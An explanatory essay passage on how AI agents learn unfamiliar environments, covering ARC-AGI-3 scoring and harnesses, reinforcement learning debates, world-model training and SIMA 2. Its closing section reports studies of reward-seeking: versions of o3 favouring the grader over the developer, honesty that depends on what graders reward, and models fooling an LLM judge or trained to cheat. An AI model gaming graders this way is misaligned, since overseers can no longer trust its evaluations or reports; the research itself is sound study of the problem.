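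The tasks also differ in ways unrelated to the source of the training data. Sokoban is hard to solve without thinking ahead, while a couplet needs one suitable word, which a poet can usually find by improvising. The Sokoban network's memory also matches the board square by square, which helps the network and makes it easier to interpret. Othello-GPT learned to represent the board accurately from recorded games, so a network can learn from records at least the state that a search would start from. Testing whether it can also learn to search from records would require training two copies of one network on Sokoban, one on recorded solutions and one on its own attempts, and looking for the arrows in both.

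## Learning an unfamiliar game by playing it

The Sokoban networks practised for tens of millions of moves, all in one game with fixed rules. A person who opens a new puzzle game usually understands it within minutes. The AI researcher François Chollet equates intelligence with that speed of learning, and in 2019 he proposed measuring it by how efficiently a system acquires skills. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same amount of practice, the more intelligent one becomes more skilled across a wide range of new tasks. Skill at a single task is weak evidence of intelligence by this standard, because enough practice can produce it in a system that could learn little else.

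Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which released an interactive test of this ability in March 2026. The technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), sets human efficiency as the target, so a system passes if it needs no more actions than people do in games it sees for the first time.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small video games with at least six levels each. At every turn the agent sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours and chooses from at most seven actions: five keypresses, an undo, and a click on one cell. Nobody tells it what the keypresses do or what counts as winning. The designers used only ideas they expect every player to have already, such as objects, symmetry, gravity and things that act on purpose, and ruled out letters, numbers and pictures of familiar things. The grid with the key and the lever would not qualify,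 because a player who knows what keys are for would have an advantage.

The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level. To rule out success by luck, it also required that a million random steps never beat any level after the first.

That check supports Patel's argument about starting rates. An agent that moved at random and learned only from finishing levels would probably get no reward after the introduction, while agents built on pretrained models now finish hard levels in tens or hundreds of actions. (An agent without pretraining might do better if it also rewarded itself for reaching new states, so this doesn't prove that pretraining is necessary.)

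### How the scoring works

Let $a$ be the number of actions the agent takes to finish a level and $h$ the number a good first-time human player takes. The foundation ranks the people who finished the level and uses the upper median, for example the third best of five. The level's score is

$$S = \min\!\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

and an unfinished level scores zero. (This is how the official scorer works, according to *VISTA* (2026), which describes a harness for these games. The equation printed in the technical report puts the square outside the cap, which would allow 132%, but the text there gives 115% as the maximum.)

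Suppose $h$ is 40 on the fourth level of a six-level game, and the agent takes 60 actions, including experiments. It scores $(40/60)^2$, or 44%. With 36 actions it would reach the cap of 115%. Level $l$ has weight $l$, so the fourth level makes up 4/21 of the game's score, and 60 actions there earn the agent 8.5 of the 19 available points.

If the agent finishes the first $k$ of $n$ levels, its score for the whole game is

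$$E = \min\!\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

The first term stops an agent from making up for unfinished levels by being very fast on the others. An agent that finishes three of six levels can score at most 6/21, or 29%. The final score is the average over all games.

An agent that scores 50% may therefore have finished every level, using 41% more actions than the human baseline, rather than only half the levels. People average less than 100%, partly because the baseline leaves out everyone who failed to finish. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates from the foundation's logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

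The score counts only actions in the game, not reasoning, running code or trying out moves in a simulation. It therefore measures how little experience an agent needs, regardless of how much computation it uses. The foundation itself lists time, computation and risk as other resources that an intelligent system would save. Counting only actions suits the question of whether an agent can learn from interaction, since mistakes outside a simulation often have serious consequences. But an agent could match people on this measure after far more deliberation than any person would need.

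### From half a percent to nearly 100

The foundation published 25 of the games. It keeps 55 semi-private for testing companies' models and another 55 fully private for its contest. The public games are easier, and the private ones deliberately use different mechanics. Developers can also study the public games while building an agent. To illustrate this, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. It keeps public scores off its official leaderboard.

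Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score on the semi-private games rose from 0.51% at launch in March to 7.78% in July. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved the July score. In between, when the foundation examined 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both models were still below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

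In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, a harness that preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

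The foundation released its results for the year on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the newest scores in the table below. These scores are presumably also for the semi-private games, given the foundation's policy on public scores.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
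| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

These results are strong evidence that an agent built on a pretrained model can work out the rules and goal of a small unfamiliar world by acting in it. The agent has to discover how its actions change the world's state, whereas Sutton discounted success in mathematics because the rules of a proof are known in advance.

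Keeping the games private prevents a model from memorising solutions, but companies can still train it on similar games. The foundation thinks this happened with its two earlier tests, which used static puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 once used the right colour names for the numbers in those puzzles, although the prompt had not mentioned colours. If companies trained models on games resembling ARC-AGI-3 before September, the models may have learned what such games tend to be like, but they would still have had to work out the rules of each new one.

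### Writing down the rules

According to ARC Prize, Astra wrote the mechanics of a game as compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. It produced this world model as text while playing, without a separate one built into the agent.

Other agents write their world model as a program. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a harness for this, which they describe in *Schema*. The language model writes a program $P$ that takes the latest observation $o_t$, an action $a_t$, and whatever the program remembers from earlier, $z_t$, and predicts the next observation:

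$$(\hat o_{t+1},\, z_{t+1}) = P(z_t,\, o_t,\, a_t)$$

The agent then works in a loop:

1. It writes or revises the program, deciding which cells form objects and what each action does to them.
2. The harness replays every action taken so far through the program and lists each case where the prediction differs from what happened. The agent revises the program to remove the mismatches.
3. The agent names a target, and an ordinary search procedure looks for actions that reach it inside the program. The target may be the end of the level or a situation that would test a rule the agent is unsure of.
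4. The harness carries out the plan one action at a time and compares each result with the prediction. At the first mismatch it discards the rest of the plan and returns control to the model.

The agent writes its own checker, which Kambhampati's loop lacked, and corrects the rules against what happens in the game. This also gives the agent a form of surprise, which Sutton says language models never have, although the agent updates a file rather than its weights.

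With Claude Fable 5, Schema finished all 25 public games and scored 99.2%, using 57% as many actions as the human total. The same model scored 58.7% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, where it could also run code and keep notes.

Zeng and colleagues removed parts of the loop one at a time to find out which ones matter. They used a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, on the ten longest games.

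| Version of Schema | Score on ten hard public games |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| No replay of past actions | 62.3% |
| No search inside the program | 59.2% |
| Rules written in prose instead of code | 58.8% |
| No comparison with predictions while acting | 52.4% |

The last change, which removed the comparison, hurt performance the most. In one level the agent had to turn a symbol and carry it to a goal without running out of energy. It assumed it could reuse the refuelling stations, but each worked only once. Without the comparison, it continued for 42 actions after its first wrong prediction, went back to an empty station and ran out of energy. Across the ten games, 58% of this version's actions came after a mismatch that should have interrupted the plan.

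On another level, the agent knew the rules but planned inefficiently without the search procedure. Its program had correctly predicted all 252 moves up to that point, but the agent worked out its route by hand and took 233 actions, while the complete system took 65. This gives some support to LeCun's case for adding a planner to a world model, although the world model here is a program that a language model wrote, not a network trained on video.

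Replaying old moves keeps the agent from forgetting what it learned from them. In a game about reflected shapes, the version of the agent without replay revised its program to fit the current level better, but the revised program agreed with only 65% of the agent's whole history, down from 98%.

An agent with a complete record of its play may not need to write the game's rules as a program. According to Faisal, Alexis Fox and co-authors won the foundation's paper prize by giving a model its full history of observations and actions and letting it search that history with code. Strands Agents, which makes a kit for building agents, reports that a similar design from the research project PRO-LONG scored about as well as Schema with 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens. Opus 4.8 clearly benefited from writing its rules as code, while Astra managed with shorthand. Stronger models may need less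 help turning observations into rules, as long as they still have the observations.

### Learning with fixed weights

The foundation's contest requires agents to run without internet access, so entrants can't call a company's best model. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) compressed an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, until it could play on a single graphics card within nine hours. The agents test ideas about a game in short batches of actions. They write confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts to files, and reread them when the context fills up and a new one begins.

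Agents do not train on the test games, so everything an agent learns about a game is in its context and its files. One submission switched to a different set of weights after six hours, but those weights came from earlier reinforcement learning, not from the games in progress.

Frieder's best entry scored 75.56 on the contest's public leaderboard, which is Kaggle's provisional ranking and not a test on the 25 public games. The company Tufa Labs won the contest with 72.56%. In March, the best model from any large company had scored about half a percent. Within nine months, entries running on much smaller machines had passed that score, though they used harnesses that people had tuned for these games. Frieder attributes the result to many separate choices rather than to any single component.

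### Model or harness

Astra's two September scores started a dispute about whether to credit the model or the harness. Constantin (2026) credits the harness in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. Even with reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points higher than at maximum effort in the standard harness.

Results for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games support the same conclusion. Two teams ran the tests, but all four scores are for the model at maximum reasoning effort.

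| Harness | What it provides | Score on public games |
|---|---|---|
| The foundation's | Recent moves and brief notes | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's | Private reasoning kept, long histories condensed | 38.3% |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding harness | Notes in files, running code | 62.3% |
| Schema | Checking, searching and comparing predictions | 96.7% |

OpenAI attributes the first increase to changing two settings in the foundation's harness. The harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn from a list of moves and short notes. It had also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Each frame has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold about forty frames at most, and many levels take more than that. With both settings changed, Sol also wrote only a sixth as much.

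NVIDIA (2026) makes the broadest claim for harnesses in *NVIDIA AVO Reaches 100% on ARC-AGI-3*. Its agent system, AVO, raised Claude Opus 5's score on the public games from 30% to 100%. AVO gives the model tools and a lasting memory, and a supervisor steps in when progress stalls. NVIDIA had built AVO to speed up programs for graphics chips and changed only the tools and the scoring to run it on ARC-AGI-3, so the design is less likely to rely on knowledge of the games.

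The foundation originally objected to harnesses because a harness can contain its designers' solution. In an early experiment, researchers built harnesses after seeing three games, and the foundation tried them on other games. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another. Official tests therefore used a single short prompt and no tools, on the principle that a generally intelligent system shouldn't need help made for the task.

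That objection applies to some harnesses much more than others. The Provider Adapter contains nothing about games. It keeps a record of what the model has already thought. A model retains nothing between calls, so some software has to keep this record if the agent is to learn at all. Testing Astra without it is a little like testing a person who can remember only what they wrote on a card. Schema provides more. Its designers chose a method for the agent, which is to write theories, test them against all the evidence and use them to plan, though the model still has to think of the theories.

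Constantin's headline is also too strong, because the same kind of memory helped an earlier model much less. Sol also had retained reasoning and condensed histories, but it scored 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra scored 99.9% on the harder semi-private games about five weeks later. With the standard harness, the best score rose from 0.5% to 81.2% between March and December. Constantin is right that people should not compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as many did, because the harnesses differ. With the same harness as Sol, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still about eight times Sol's score.

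The harness mattered less on DiG-bench, a set of text games in which an agent has to discover hidden rules about short strings of symbols and loses lives for wrong answers. Zeng and colleagues tested Astra on the 21 public games. At medium reasoning effort, it won 11 with a basic harness and 19 with Schema. At maximum effort, it won 19 with the basic harness and all 21 with Schema. A capable model that reasons for long enough evidently does much of what Schema organises without the harness.

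Whether an *agent* can learn its surroundings doesn't depend on which of its parts produced the result, as long as people didn't supply the answers. But Sutton asks whether the network learns, and none of these results show that it does, because the weights didn't change during any game.

### Exploring first and answering questions later

As in the grid with the lever, an agent can win at ARC-AGI-3 without understanding the whole game. The scoring encourages this because experiments use up actions. Even restarting a level counts as an action (*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, 2026).

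WorldTest, a 2025 protocol by Warrier and colleagues, avoids this by letting the agent explore for as long as it chooses before it gets a task. Their benchmark AutumnBench applies the protocol to 43 small grid worlds, including plant growth, sandcastles and the matchstick game Nim. Each world has three tests. The agent must choose which of six options fills in a covered part of the picture, rearrange part of the grid to match a target without restarting, and report the first step at which a changed rule made a difference. Late reports get partial credit, but premature ones get none.

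Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People did better than every model in every world. The researchers used the 80th percentile of 20 human attempts at each problem to represent an engaged player, while each model had one attempt.

People and models also explored differently. Restarting made up about an eighth of people's actions, and waiting to see what would happen made up another eighth. Together, these made up less than 7% of the models' actions, and Claude Sonnet 4 never restarted in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a restart, people tended to repeat much of what they had done before, as one would in a controlled experiment, changing only one detail. The models repeated themselves far less. They also often noticed that a test contradicted the rules they had learned, but still answered according to the old rules.

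These results come from models that have long since been replaced, and agents like Schema now do both things those models neglected. But AutumnBench, unlike ARC-AGI-3, can test knowledge that wasn't needed to win a game. Letting Astra explore a game freely and then testing it on parts of it that weren't needed to win would show how much of its skill is general knowledge of that game's world.

### What short, predictable games leave out

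In ARC-AGI-3 the same actions always have the same results, so the foundation can check a game by replaying a recording. Schema depends on this consistency, because its agent treats a single wrong prediction as proof that its program is missing a rule. If a lever moves only 70% of the time, any program that predicts one definite result will be wrong on at least 30% of pulls. The agent would need to estimate probabilities and decide when a surprise is due to chance, which takes many more actions. If a key slips from the agent's hand 5% of the time, an agent that picks it up twenty times has a 36% chance of never seeing it slip. AutumnBench includes chance in 17 of its 43 worlds, and the models of 2025 unexpectedly did better in those than in the predictable ones.

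The games also stay the same while the agent thinks, so it can reason for as long as it likes without penalty. A robot or a trading program can't, because conditions keep changing, and in most workplaces other people change things while the agent deliberates.

Most ARC-AGI-3 games take people only a few minutes, and none should take much more than twenty. Zeng and colleagues tested longer play with MazeBench, a maze game in which an agent collects gems over tens of thousands of interactions. Using Astra, Schema matched the median of the 50 best human players, so the approach can keep working for much longer than one ARC-AGI-3 game. But a score averaged over separate games can't show whether playing the first forty-nine makes an agent any better at the fiftieth.

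Finally, although nobody tells the agent the goal of each game, it can see when it has reached that goal because its level number goes up. A coding agent that has misunderstood what a client wants may get no such signal for weeks.

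## Training on the agent's own attempts

An agent ends a game of ARC-AGI-3 with the same weights it had at the start. Its attempts change the weights only if someone trains it on them, usually with reinforcement learning. AI companies do this on a large scale with mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. Researchers agree that this training raises scores, but disagree about whether the model gains new abilities or only uses more reliably what it had already learned.

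### How an attempt changes the weights

The usual method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). One round goes like this:

1. The model attempts the same task several times, say eight. It picks its tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. A checker scores each attempt, typically 1 if the final answer is right or the program passes its tests, and 0 otherwise.
3. The training software compares each score $r_i$ with the rest of the group and computes an advantage,

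$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

4. Training raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others.
5. The changed model makes new attempts, and the round repeats with other tasks.

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. The share of groups containing both outcomes is 15% at a success rate of 2%, nearly 100% at a success rate of 50%, and 8% at a success rate of 99%. The model therefore learns mostly from tasks it sometimes solves, which is why it needs a usable success rate to begin with.

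Step 4 also has a brake. Let $\rho$ be the present probability of an output divided by its probability when the model produced it. Training maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where "clip" holds $\rho$ between the two limits. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a successful output stops pulling on the weights once it has become 20% more likely, so a few lucky attempts can't drag the model far in one round.

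Every step in an attempt gets the same advantage. If an agent fixes a bug after three pointless detours, training makes the detours more likely too. Only averaging over many attempts separates the detours from the steps that helped.

### One try and many tries

Researchers find out what a model could solve before this training by letting it try each problem many times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, pass@k is $1 - (1-p)^k$, the same formula as for repeated guesses in Kambhampati's loop.

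A model that solves a problem on 2% of its attempts has a pass@256, the probability that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, of $1 - 0.98^{256}$, or 99.4%. If training raises its success rate to 90%, pass@1 rises by 88 percentage points, but pass@256 rises by less than one. Comparing the two measures therefore helps to distinguish training that makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve from training that lets it solve new ones.

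In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for models with up to 32 billion weights, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems at $k=1$, but as $k$ rose into the tens or hundreds, the starting models caught up and then did better. On one mathematics test, a starting model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at $k=128$.

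Lucky guesses don't explain the starting model's correct answers on hard problems. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind its correct answers to 25 school problems that it got right less than 5% of the time, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. On a harder competition test, the starting model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could. It also assigned the trained model's solutions a high probability, so it might well have written them itself.

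Training can reduce the range of problems a model can solve even as it raises the model's average success rate. Suppose a model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 11% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%. In one run that Yue and colleagues followed, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26% to 43% while pass@256 steadily declined.

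*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) explains such losses with an equation like the one biologists use for competing species. In a simplified form, if $p_i$ is the share of attempts that use strategy $i$ and $f_i$ is how well that strategy does,

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\,(f_i - \bar f)$$

where $\bar f$ is the average over all attempts. Say that 90% of attempts use a strategy that works 90% of the time, and the rest use one that works 60% of the time. The average is 87%, so the second strategy shrinks even though it is usually right. If some rare problem yields only to that strategy, the model gradually loses the ability to solve it.

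Yue and colleagues also tested distillation, in which a small model trains on solutions written by a stronger one. The distilled model beat its starting model at every $k$. This control shows that pass@k can detect an increase in ability. Most of their models answered self-contained questions, and they suggest that reinforcement learning might also increase ability with longer training, better exploration and many rounds of interaction with an environment.

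### Longer training and combined skills

Longer training was the first of these to get a serious test. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) extended reinforcement learning well beyond the usual length and reported that it found strategies the starting models did not reach even with extensive sampling. But according to NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, the gains shrank after thousands of steps, and performance then stagnated or got worse. NVIDIA's next method makes more attempts at each problem.

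A model could also learn something new by combining skills it already has. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this with small functions on strings of letters. For example, if $f$ reverses a word and $g$ doubles each letter, applying both turns "cat" into "ttaacc". Their model first learned the functions separately. Reinforcement learning then taught it to apply combinations it had never seen. It also managed chains of more than two functions, which it had not practised. The skill of combining carried over to a different task, as long as the model knew that task's basic operations. Ordinary next-token training on the same data produced none of these results.

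Other experiments have been less encouraging. In *OMEGA* (2025), models practised two mathematical skills separately, often scoring over 69% on each, but still failed almost all problems that needed both. Unlike Yuan's models, they had not practised any combined problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practising combined tasks also improved the single skills, while practising single skills helped much less with combined tasks. A tool-using agent should therefore practise whole workflows, in which the result of one call determines the next, as well as individual calls.

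*Select and Improve* (2026) conflicts more directly with Yuan's result. Its models practised chains of three to five algebra problems. They could already do each part separately, but reinforcement learning helped only if they had first seen worked examples with two parts, in which case it helped a great deal. One possible reason is that a model is much more likely to get a pair right by chance than a long chain, so Yuan's models may have received rewards to learn from, while these models received none.

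The cleanest evidence for new abilities comes from an artificial language, where the researchers knew everything the model had seen in pretraining. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, a model first learned simple rules for rewriting strings of symbols, then trained with a reward only for the right final answer. It learned to solve new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more attempts. Simply fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts helped only at first.

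### Where the dispute stood in late 2026

Studies of ordinary mathematics training have mostly agreed with Yue and colleagues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school problems that a small model got wrong before training when it always chose the most likely token, but got right afterwards. With random sampling, the model from before this training solved 60% of them within four tries and all 29 within 64. In another experiment, much of the early improvement came from putting answers in the required format, but 2,000 further training steps raised accuracy, measured separately from formatting, from 30% to 41%.

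*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) separates three possible reasons for a higher pass@1: the model finishes before it runs out of tokens, answers more reliably, or solves problems it could not solve before. A problem counts as newly solved only if the starting model finished eight attempts and got all of them wrong. This test can overcount such problems, since a model with a 2% success rate fails eight times in a row 85% of the time, but they were still rare.

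Two other studies offer some evidence that training can produce something new. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) intervened on a starting model as it worked on hard competition problems, and traced the gain from training to a few decisions that this model would not make. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that 13 internal features linked to reasoning had no measurable role early in training and a clear one by the end. It concludes that training built them from scratch. That is possible, but a feature that the model already had and almost never used would look much the same.

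Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that improving the single steps of a solution is enough to produce long solutions that the starting model did not have. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each right 40% of the time. It succeeds about once in 10,000 attempts, and has less than a 3% chance of finding a solution in 256 tries. If training raises each step to 80%, the model succeeds on 11% of single attempts. By any test of practical size it has gained an ability, although the original model would almost certainly have succeeded too if given 44,000 tries.

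For an agent, the size of the gap matters more than what it is called, because an agent rarely gets 44,000 tries and may get only one if its mistakes are serious. Patel's argument implied that a model can learn to solve problems it almost never solved before. The controlled experiments support this when the solution combines skills the model already has. There is much less evidence that models find wholly new methods this way. *OMEGA* also tested for those, and accuracy stayed near zero in most cases.

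### Learning from what the environment does

Patel complained that pass-or-fail rewards ignore almost everything the agent observes along the way. In the grid with the lever, an agent that tries the key while the lever is down gets no reward, but it sees that the door stays shut. Even a failed attempt therefore contains an example of the transition function.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, used such examples without any reward. They started from recordings of experts. At each situation in a recording, the model proposed several actions of its own, and the researchers carried them out to see what happened. On a travel website, for instance, entering an invalid date produces an error message. They then trained the model in one of two ways:

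- It learned to predict the result $s'$ of each action $a$ in situation $s$, by minimising $-\log p(s' \mid s, a)$, and afterwards learned to imitate the expert.
- It wrote an explanation of why the expert's action had led to a better result than its own, and then learned to produce both the explanation and the expert's action.

Both methods beat plain imitation in all eight environments, with each of three small models. For a model with 8 billion weights, success in an online shop rose from 47% to 59% with prediction and 58% with explanations. In travel planning, where a plan must satisfy many constraints, it rose from 17% to 25% with prediction and 32% with explanations. The shopping agents trained on an eighth of the expert recordings did better than one trained by imitation on all of them.

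The explanations had to be based on real results. When the model justified the expert's choices without seeing the results of its own alternatives, training on those justifications cut success in the shop from 47% to 25%. Zhang and colleagues think many of the justifications contained invented facts.

They then added reinforcement learning in three environments. Agents that had first learned from their own actions outperformed those that had only imitated experts, and agents with neither kind of preparation did worst and trained unstably. This is consistent with Patel's view that a good start is valuable, although part of that start now comes from the agent's own actions. The method still depends on experts, because the agent starts exploring from situations in their recordings.

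*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), from Columbia University, Microsoft Research and Dartmouth College, does without the experts. Its method, RWML, applies reinforcement learning to prediction itself:

1. The model acts in the environment by itself and records each situation, action and result.
2. The researchers drop most of the examples that are too easy to predict.
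3. Given a situation and an action, the model reasons in writing and then predicts the result $\hat s'$.
4. A separate network turns the prediction and the real result into embeddings. The model gets a reward of 1 if the two are close enough,

$$1 - \cos\big(E(\hat s'),\, E(s')\big) < \tau$$

and 0 otherwise, where $\tau$ is a fixed threshold.

5. GRPO changes the weights. The same network later chooses the actions.

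Comparing meanings instead of exact wording lets the model describe a result in different words. The team tested RWML on household tasks in ALFWorld and on τ²-bench, where an agent uses software tools to handle requests from a customer played by a language model.

| Training | ALFWorld success | τ²-bench success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| Reward for correct format only | 15.1% | 32.2% |
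| Next-token prediction of results | 2.8% | 27.9% |
| RWML | 32.6% | 38.8% |
| Reward for task success | 81.0% | 38.0% |
| RWML, then reward for task success | 87.9% | 43.7% |

RWML thus added 6.9 and 5.7 percentage points over training on task success alone. In customer service, training the model only to predict results helped about as much as training it on task success, even though the training signal did not include whether it had solved a task. The format-only run used the same data and budget, so neither practice with the format nor exposure to the environment explains the gain. The share of the agent's tool calls that were invalid also fell from 25% to 9%, though the training did not reward valid calls.

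The third row supports what researchers told Patel, that simply training a model on everything it observes doesn't work well. This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who also trained their models to predict results token by token, but they then trained the models on expert actions, which probably restored the ability to act. Plain prediction also damaged other knowledge. After training on ALFWorld this way, the model scored 10 points lower on a test of general knowledge, compared with 2 points lower with RWML.

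RWML also has weaknesses. A model with 7 billion weights learned little that helped it with customer service, while stronger models gained substantially. When the predictions were scored by another language model rather than by comparing embeddings, the trained model sometimes learned to write answers that fooled the judge. Comparing embeddings is harder to exploit, but it might miss a small, crucial difference, such as the one between "the door opens" and "the door stays shut". Both studies used models far smaller than today's best, so they don't show how much such training would improve those.

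### SIMA 2 in games it has not seen

SIMA 2, a generalist agent from Google DeepMind, plays three-dimensional video games. It looks at the screen and operates a virtual keyboard and mouse, whereas the previous agents read text and choose among commands. Its core is a small version of Google's language model Gemini (SIMA Team, 2025). The team trained it mainly on recordings of people playing, then with reinforcement learning on tasks that software could check.

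Gemini rarely succeeds at these games without such training. Even after considerable work on the prompts, the small version completed 3% of tasks in the training environments and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7%. Pretraining had taught the agent about campfires and axes, but not how to control its character. After training, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor and came close to experienced human players.

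The team kept some games out of the training. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while SIMA 1 did so in two. In ASKA, a Viking survival game, SIMA 2 also did clearly better than SIMA 1, which could do little more than open the map or pick up nearby items. These games are hard for beginners. People who had played other video games but not these succeeded on their first attempt at about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of the ASKA tasks, and they improved within two or three tasks.

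SIMA 2 then practised in ASKA without human demonstrations. One copy of Gemini looked at the game and proposed a task that seemed achievable, and SIMA 2 attempted it. Another copy scored a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The team trained the next version of the agent on these scored attempts, and that version produced the next batch.

The first version of the agent passed fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of ASKA tasks. After several rounds of training, it passed all of them, with a higher average score than experienced human players. In the full method, Gemini also chose the tasks, so it could focus on what the agent did badly, such as using the game's unfamiliar crafting menu. The resulting agent got much further through the game than the original SIMA 2 when following people's instructions, and built a shelter within an hour.

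The shelter is useful evidence because whether the agent built it doesn't depend on Gemini, which scored both the agent and the human players. The team had adjusted Gemini's scoring instructions to match human preferences on a small set of videos, but an agent that trains against a judge can learn the judge's mistakes. The experiment is also some evidence against Kambhampati's view that a model improves only if something reliable outside it checks its attempts, since Gemini is not a reliable checker in his sense. But recognising from a video that somebody has put out a campfire is much easier than checking a long plan, and people had helped to calibrate the judge.

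Practice in one kind of environment also helped SIMA 2 in another. The agent trained in city scenes generated by Genie 3, a network that produces explorable worlds from a description. Its scores on many of the training tasks rose by 25 points or more, and it also improved on most of the test tasks, which were set in natural landscapes. The tasks mainly involved navigation, so the result gives little evidence about crafting or fighting in a new world.

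The SIMA Team report that the agent struggles with long tasks that need many steps of reasoning and checks on whether it has reached the goal. Its memory of the game is short, because a longer context would slow its reactions. It also still has trouble with precise movements and complex scenes. The team describe the loss in Gemini's other abilities as modest, but it is noticeable for an agent that is supposed to keep acquiring skills. After all the training, its score was 15% lower than the original model's on a mathematics competition and 20% lower on a science test.

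### Learning to please the grader

Training reinforces whatever earns a high score, which may differ from what the designers wanted. A model could learn to do the task well, or it could learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) points out that the two kinds of model behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, and differ only when it rewards something else.

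Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, therefore created conflicts. They took two copies of the same model and trained each on invented articles and textbook pages. According to the first copy's documents, graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python), while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The second copy's documents reversed the preferences. Both copies then wrote programs. If $f$ is the use of list comprehensions, $G$ the grader and $D$ the developer, the grader gap is

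$$\text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Suppose the first copy uses list comprehensions in 80% of programs and the second in 30%, a gap of 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the developer would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap near zero. The second copy matters because documents about list comprehensions might make any model use them more.

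The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during one long reinforcement learning run, which aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to be larger in later versions. The gaps stayed small when the documents set users or developers against a fictional EU regulation, with no grader involved, so the model had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

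The same thing happened with honesty. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. The late version's honesty depended heavily on whether its documents described graders as rewarding honest failure or completion at any cost, while the early version's depended on this much less. A model like the late one could pass an honesty test because it infers that the test rewards honesty, and then break its promises elsewhere.

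The measure seems sound. When Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained an open OpenAI model to cheat for reward, the model's grader gap rose from 33 to 86 points. The o3 result comes from a single run of an older model before safety training, so it doesn't measure how strong the tendency is in current products. The tendency may not be confined to that run, however, because OpenAI also found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about their tests and graders as such training went on.

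### Why such strategies spread

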